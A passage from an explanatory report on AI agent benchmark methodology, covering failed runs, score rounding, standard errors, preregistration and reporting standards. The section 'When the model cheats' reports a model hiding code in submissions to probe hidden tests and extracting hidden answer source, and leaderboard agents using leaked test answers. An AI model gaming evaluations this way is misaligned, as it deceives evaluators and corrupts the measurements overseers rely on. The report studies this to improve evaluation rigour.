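| High difficulty (15) | 11.67% | 35/300 | 20 |
| All (75) | 17.12% | 244/1,425 | 19 |

The most likely explanation is that OpenAI recalculated the score from 20 passes, one of which was missing at least one medium-difficulty result. The script would then have dropped that pass from the medium group and the overall score, but kept it in the other two groups.

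The medal counts support this. The 19 complete passes won 244 medals, 61 in medium competitions and 183 in the low and high groups. All 20 passes won 158 + 35 = 193 medals in those two groups, so the incomplete pass must have won 10 of them, close to the average of 9.65 per pass. The later scores for AIDE with GPT-4o fit the same pattern, with 37 passes in the low and medium groups and 36 in the high group and overall.

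The rule for incomplete passes had little effect on this entry, because only one of the 20 passes was incomplete. If that pass had won about three medium-difficulty medals, which is typical for this agent, counting its missing results as failures would have given 17.1%. The increase from 16.9% therefore comes mainly from using a different set of passes, and it is far smaller than the original standard error of 1.1 points.

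The error beside the score changed too, from 1.1 to 0.61, and here the formula seems to be responsible. The older figure matches a calculation that treats all 1,200 runs as independent, with the same chance of success:

√(0.169 × 0.831 / 1,200) = 1.1%

OpenAI now asks for the standard error of the mean across passes, which measures how much the medal rate varies from one pass to the next. The effect of this change is clearest for Operand, whose score is 39.56% in both versions of the leaderboard but whose error fell from 3.26 points to 0.44. Treating 225 runs as independent gives an error of 3.26 points, while calculating the error across three passes with 29, 30 and 30 medals gives 0.44.

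The older entry for an agent called FM Agent seems to use a third formula. Its error of 1.78 points matches the largest distance between any pass and the average, while the later version gives 0.89. The older errors for Operand and FM Agent were therefore different quantities and could not be compared directly.

Variation across passes is the better measure of how much a score would change if the evaluator ran the same 75 competitions again. The formula for independent runs exaggerates this variation because it does not account for some competitions being reliably easy for an agent and others reliably hard. But three passes are too few to measure it well. If Operand had won 27, 30 and 32 medals instead, its average would have been the same and its error would have been 1.9 points.

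The leaderboard uses the same 75 competitions for every agent. OpenAI knows that several have faults, including missing data and files that reveal test answers, but asks entrants to include them in their overall scores until a second version of the benchmark is ready.

### Converting 477 problems to 500

OpenAI published a score of 69.1% for its o3 model on SWE-bench Verified, but it tested the model on only 477 of the 500 problems because the other 23 would not run on its infrastructure. Counting those 23 as all failed, and then as all solved, gives the lowest and highest scores o3 could have had on all 500.

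The published rate of 69.1% on 477 problems is probably an average over several attempts, because 329 solved problems would give 69.0% and 330 would give 69.2%.

- If o3 would have failed all 23 missing problems, its score on the full set is 329.6/500 = 65.9%.
- If it would have solved all 23, its score is 352.6/500 = 70.5%.

The range is 4.6 points wide. The score would stay at 69.1% only if o3 solved the missing problems at the same rate as the others, and there is no particular reason to expect that. Problems that are hard to run may use unusual or demanding software, which might also make them harder to solve.

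Suppose another company's model scores 68.0% on all 500 problems. It appears to trail o3 by 1.1 points, but o3's score on the full set could be anywhere from 65.9% to 70.5%. The published scores therefore don't show which model is better.

If the other company publishes its result for each problem and OpenAI identifies the 23 it left out, anyone can compare the two models on the same 477 problems without new runs. The second model solved 340 problems in total, so its score on those 477 must be between 317/477 = 66.5% and 340/477 = 71.3%. The individual results would show the exact score.

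Leaving out 23 problems doesn't prevent comparisons among OpenAI's own models if the company leaves out the same ones each time. The omission then changes what the benchmark covers but affects every model in the same way.

### When the model cheats

Evaluators face the same choice between excluding a run and scoring it as zero when the run finishes but its result isn't legitimate. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

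METR's estimate of the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | |

The estimates vary so much partly because of how a time horizon is calculated. METR fits a curve to success rates against task length, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If the curve is fairly flat near that point, a modest change in the success rate changes the time horizon a lot.

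Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks. In ten runs of eight-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly in four, fails honestly in three and cheats in three. Its success rate on the longer tasks is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the runs with cheating are excluded and 70% if they count as successes. The model's time horizon is the task length at which a logistic (S-shaped) curve, fitted to the two success rates against the logarithm of task length, crosses 50%. It is 5.8, 10.9 or 29.5 hours, respectively. Counting cheating as success instead of failure therefore less than doubles the success rate on the longer tasks but makes the horizon about five times as long.

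Discarding the cheating runs also left METR with no data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable. This is why the estimate that excludes those runs has such a wide confidence interval. The same problem arises when every run of a task crashes.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is how often the model completes a task within the rules, but it may understate what the model can do, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the run avoids assuming that the model would have failed, but it treats cheating as unrelated to difficulty, when a model may well cheat more on tasks it can't solve. Counting cheating as success credits the model for finding a flaw in the test instead of doing the work.

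METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks.

The MLE-bench leaderboard publishes scores from agents that used leaked test answers and marks the entries whose developers have disclosed this. Its two highest-scoring entries, Disarray and LoongFlow, are both marked. Under METR's standard rule, any run that exploited such a leak would instead count as a failure.

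Two evaluators' results wouldn't be fully comparable even if both scored cheating runs by the same rule. METR believes that the wording of a task and the prompts in the harness can affect how often a model cheats. An evaluator that stated the rules more forcefully might see less cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol and estimate a different time horizon, even if it also counted every cheating run as a failure.

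## Fixing the rule in advance and reporting what happened

An evaluator who picks a failure-handling rule after seeing the scores can favour the agent they expected to win, even without meaning to. Writing the rule down before the first run removes most of that freedom. In most countries, medical researchers have to register a clinical trial's methods and analysis plan in advance. Carro, Burnell and colleagues adapt this practice to AI evaluations in *PREP-Eval*. Evaluators upload their plan to a time-stamped repository before they collect any data, and explain every departure from it in the final report.

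A time stamp on the plan doesn't prove that the evaluator hadn't already done the runs. Carro and colleagues argue that public registration discourages evaluators from doing the runs first, because outsiders may ask for changes to the plan that finished runs can't satisfy. Start times in the run logs provide another check.

### A protocol for failed runs

The protocol below would suit a comparison of research agents' ability. It fits on one page, and an evaluator can write it before choosing the agents.

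| Class | Typical evidence | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure failure | Provider errors, a lost machine, the same fault in other agents' runs | Resume if the saved state is complete; otherwise rerun up to twice, then exclude |
| Agent-caused failure | The agent's own command filled the disk or memory | Grade the submission folder; give the floor score if it holds nothing valid |
| Task time limit reached | The harness's clock | Grade the submission folder in the same way |
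| Refusal or safety stop | The API response or the transcript | Count as a failure and report the number separately |
| Grader failure | A finished run with no grade | Repair the grader and regrade every run the fault could have affected |
| Unclear | Missing logs, or reviewers who disagree | Treat as agent-caused in the main score and as an exclusion in a second score |

The rule for unclear cases gives evaluators a reason to keep good logs. If they could exclude every unexplained crash, a developer testing its own agent would gain from losing the evidence. In a test for dangerous capabilities, an unclear run should instead count as a possible success.

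The protocol also names the two people who will classify each failure. They should work without knowing the model or the score and record each decision before the rerun starts, because a successful rerun would tempt them to conclude that the first attempt was unlucky.

A few pilot runs will show whether the definitions work. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends starting with small runs and labelling every log as a debugging, development or final run. Without these labels, an evaluator could dismiss a disappointing final run as a test of the harness, or report a lucky test run as final.

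Preregistration, as NAAIMES describes it, includes a draft of the results report, which evaluators write and approve before they start working with the model. For failed runs, that means preparing the table of counts with its cells empty.

### When to stop and repair

The protocol needs a failure rate at which the evaluator stops the evaluation and repairs the infrastructure. Inspect's fail_on_error setting is a convenient starting point. Treating each run as one sample, it works like this:

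| Setting | Errors allowed | 20 planned runs | 60 planned runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| True (the default) | None | Stops at the 1st error | Stops at the 1st error |
| 0.1 | 10% of runs | Stops at the 3rd | Stops at the 7th |
| 5 | Five runs | Stops at the 6th | Stops at the 6th |
| False | Any number | Never stops | Never stops |

The default is too strict for most research evaluations. In Anthropic's memory experiments, the lowest infrastructure error rate was 0.5%. At that rate, an evaluation of 60 runs would have a 26% chance of at least one error. At the highest rate, 5.8%, the chance would be 97%.

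A proportional threshold is more practical, but it is unreliable when there are few runs. The next table gives the chance that a 10% threshold stops the evaluation, assuming errors occur independently across runs.

| True error rate | 20 runs | 60 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 3% |
| 10% | 32% | 39% |
| 20% | 79% | 97% |

With 20 runs, an infrastructure problem that ruins one run in five would fail to trigger the threshold about a fifth of the time. An evaluator with so few runs should investigate every crash as it happens and pause the evaluation after two crashes with the same cause.

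Evaluators can also base the threshold on the precision they need. Each lost run widens the worst-case range by 5 percentage points when there are 20 runs and by 1.7 points when there are 60. An evaluator who can accept a range of 5 points can therefore lose one run out of 20, or three out of 60. This limit is half the 10% threshold, but it applies to runs that still have no result after reruns, and the alarm should go off earlier.

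Automatic retries can hide frequent crashes from a failure threshold. Inspect counts a sample as failed only after its retries run out. If 15% of attempts crash and the harness retries each crashed run once, about 2% of runs end in an error, and a 10% threshold would almost never stop the evaluation. The evaluator should therefore count crashed first attempts separately.

The harness also can't distinguish agent-caused crashes from infrastructure failures. In the 60-run example, nine crashes exceed the 10% threshold, but if the agent caused three of them, the infrastructure error rate is exactly 10% and does not exceed it. The sensible response to the seventh crash is to stop launching new runs, let healthy ones finish, and classify the crashes so far. If the agent caused enough of them to keep the infrastructure error rate within the threshold, the evaluation can continue unchanged.

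*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends the stricter approach of detecting when tools that depend on outside services are interrupted and terminating the evaluation, so that its users know about the interruptions. That makes sense for a benchmark that takes an hour, but terminating a day-long evaluation could lose many hours of sound work, and pausing it would inform the evaluator just as well.

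After a repair, the evaluator has to use the logs, not the scores, to decide which finished runs to keep. The same rule must apply to successful and failed runs, as in the earlier slow-disk example.

### The minimum report

Readers need to see what happened to every planned run. The table below shows this for the 60-run example, assuming the evaluator planned 20 runs on each of three tasks and had no budget for reruns.

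| | All tasks | Short task | Medium task | Long task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Started | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Succeeded | 24 | 13 | 8 | 3 |
| Finished but failed the task | 27 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Infrastructure: provider outage | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Infrastructure: machine fault | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Agent-caused: out of memory | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Unclear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
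| Rerun | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Excluded | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Scored | 54 | 20 | 19 | 15 |

The scored runs include the three memory crashes, which count as failures. Coverage is 90% overall (54 of 60 runs) but only 75% on the long task.

The headline score should appear under at least two rules, and here four are easy to calculate:

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude infrastructure failures, pool all runs | 24/54 | 44.4% |
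| Exclude infrastructure failures, average the tasks | (65.0% + 42.1% + 20.0%)/3 | 42.4% |
| Count every crash as zero | 24/60 | 40.0% |
| Exclude every crash | 24/51 | 47.1% |

The average over tasks is the best main score here, because five of the six excluded runs were on the hardest task and pooling the remaining runs raises the score by 2 points. Readers could not have seen this if the report had included only the first column of counts.

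If the evaluator had rerun each of the six lost runs once and three of the reruns had succeeded, the table would show 60 planned runs, 66 started, 6 rerun, none excluded and a score of 27/60 = 45.0%. "Planned" and "started" need separate rows because reruns make them differ, and an evaluation with 60 planned runs and 90 started ones may deserve suspicion even if its coverage is complete.

The report also has to state the limits on each run and how the harness enforced them, including both memory settings. A sufficient entry might read: "32 GB guaranteed, container killed at 96 GB (3x); 24 hours of working time, excluding failed API calls; one H100 GPU, not shared." If the evaluator tested several agents, the report needs to give separate counts for each, with any differences in limits listed beside them.

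Clinical researchers present the same sort of information in a participant flow diagram, which the CONSORT reporting standard for randomised trials requires. The boxes show how many people the researchers screened, assigned to each group, treated, lost track of and analysed, with reasons for the losses. Each treatment group has its own column, so readers can easily see if one group lost far more people than another. The numbers have to add up from one box to the next, which makes it hard to leave out participants without explanation.

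An agent evaluation could use the same layout, with one column per agent. It would also need a box for reruns, which the trial layout lacks because a patient can't restart a trial.

### Rollout cards

A table of counts lets readers see what the evaluator decided, but they need the underlying records to check whether the decisions were right. *Rollout Cards*, whose audit found no repository that printed failures beside its headline score, proposes a standard bundle of files for publishing them. A "rollout" is the paper's word for the record of one run, and the bundle has four main parts:

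- the record itself, covering the task, the agent's actions, the environment's responses, the files produced, the timing, and any failures or cancellations
- a registry of reporting rules, which identifies the code and settings behind each published score
- a "drops manifest" for each rule, which lists what that rule left out
- a statement of what the publisher has redacted or restricted, and why

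The drops manifest, which matters most for failed runs, records which fields and rows the scoring code read, which filters it applied and which details it merged. In the 60-run example, the manifest for the 44.4% score would list six excluded runs and the filter that removed them, while the manifest for the 40.0% score would list no exclusions. Someone who disagreed with one of the six classifications could change it and recalculate the score without rerunning the agent.

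The format also keeps the old note in the file when a new one replaces it as the current note on a run. If an evaluator stored failure labels as notes and later changed a crash from "agent-caused" to "infrastructure", a reader could see both labels and when each was added.

The researchers have published 21 such bundles, 17 of them with traces of what the agents did. The MLE-bench bundle has submissions and verdicts but no traces. Readers can use it to regrade the results under another rule, but not to find out why a run crashed.

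A card can't show runs that the evaluator never recorded, and *Rollout Cards* acknowledges that the format doesn't prevent selective reporting. Preregistration partly addresses this problem, because if the plan specified 60 runs and the published bundle holds only 50, readers can see that some are missing.

### Checklists and official guidance

Existing guidance supports most of these steps but doesn't combine them into a report on failed runs. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist by Zhu and colleagues covers task setup, grading and reporting for benchmark developers. Its setup items include managing rate limits, keeping outside services available and clearing away everything left by earlier runs. Its 13 reporting items include open code and data, statistical significance, comparisons with baselines, and evidence of how much any unavoidable flaw affects the results. The paper's summary of these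 items doesn't mention the number of failed runs, though a count of lost runs would fit naturally under the item about flaws. When the researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, including MLE-bench, none met every reporting criterion.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes three groups of practices: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. The practices are voluntary and apply to agents as well as language models.

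The NAAIMES guidance followed in July 2026 and builds on the NIST draft. It asks evaluators to document any problem they find, consider whether to rerun the affected part, and record what they did about it. It also asks them to sort failures into categories and to keep full logs, along with the model version, provider, code version and settings. These records would supply everything needed for the table of counts, but the guidance doesn't ask for the table. The guidance formally excludes agent evaluations. It notes that many of its practices apply to them anyway, and refers readers to the NIST draft and METR's protocol for the rest.

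### Cost, confidentiality and new kinds of failure

Kirgis and colleagues say log analysis is rare because it takes time and money, and because skipping it has no consequences. Free tools save some of that time and money. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) provides a method with working code, partly for checking whether an evaluation worked as intended.

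The extra work is a weak objection to the minimum report, though. The evaluator has to decide what to do with every crashed run anyway, and writing down the decision takes a minute. Even if each of the nine crashes took an hour to investigate, that would add only nine hours to an evaluation that may have used over 1,000 GPU-hours.

Publishing full records takes more storage, but text takes up little space. The 1,980 runs of τ-bench in the published rollout cards take up about 180 MB in total. The models that a research agent trains are much larger, and 60 copies of a seven-billion-parameter model would need about 780 GiB. An evaluator could publish the logs and scores for every run and keep the model files only until the period for challenging the results ends.

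Confidential tasks are a better reason to withhold transcripts. Transcripts of a cybersecurity test could teach someone how to carry out an attack, and published transcripts of any test could end up in the training data of future models. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators controlled access. A rollout card can state that the publisher has withheld the transcripts, and Carro and colleagues allow evaluators to register a plan privately with a trusted third party. These concerns don't justify withholding the run counts, because an entry such as "Task 7: 20 planned, 5 lost to a provider outage" reveals almost nothing about the task itself.

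The hardest objection to answer is that a protocol can't anticipate every failure. NAAIMES warns that a provider may change how it serves a model, for instance by reducing the context length, the amount of text the model can take in at once. An agent might then do worse in 12 of its 60 runs without crashing, and a protocol written for crashed runs would have no rule for those 12.

Preregistration allows this, since evaluators may depart from a plan if they explain why. But they might write the new rule to suit the results. To reduce that risk, someone who hasn't seen the scores can write the rule and apply it to every run within the affected dates, for all agents. In this example, all 12 runs would be repeated, including any that succeeded. The report should then give the score under both the original plan and the new rule, so that readers can see how much the conclusion depends on a decision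 made partway through.

### Reading a report that gives only a score

Most published scores come without any of these counts. A reader who can contact the evaluator should ask:

- How many runs did you plan for each agent and task, and how many did you start?
- How many have no score, and what stopped them?
- What did you do with those runs, and did you decide before seeing the results?
- Who chose which runs to repeat, and did they know the scores?
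- Did every agent have the same time and memory limits, enforced in the same way?

Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 percentage points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. That threshold is too low for a research evaluation with 60 runs, because chance alone gives a 40% score a standard error of about 6 points.

If the report gives coverage, the reader can calculate a range for the full result. For example, a score might be 44.4% with coverage of 90%. If the evaluator excluded the missing runs, successes make up 0.9 × 44.4% = 40.0% of planned runs, and the full result is between 40.0% and 50.0%. If the evaluator counted the missing runs as zeros, the full result is between 44.4% and 54.4%. A reader who doesn't know which rule applied can only place it between 40.0% and 54.4%.

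Coverage doesn't show why scores are missing. Two agents could both have 90% coverage, one because of a network outage and the other because the evaluator excluded its memory crashes. A large difference in coverage between agents is a warning sign, but equal coverage doesn't prove that the evaluator treated them equally. Even with 100% coverage, some runs may have failed, since the evaluator may have filled the gaps with zeros or repeated runs until each had a score.

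Readers can sometimes tell from the score alone that runs are missing. If an evaluator planned 60 pass/fail runs and reports a success rate of 44.4%, the denominator can't be 60, because 26 successes would give 43.3% and 27 would give 45.0%. The only denominator from 46 to 60 that fits is 54. Unless the evaluator averaged over tasks or lost at least a quarter of the runs, six are missing from the score.
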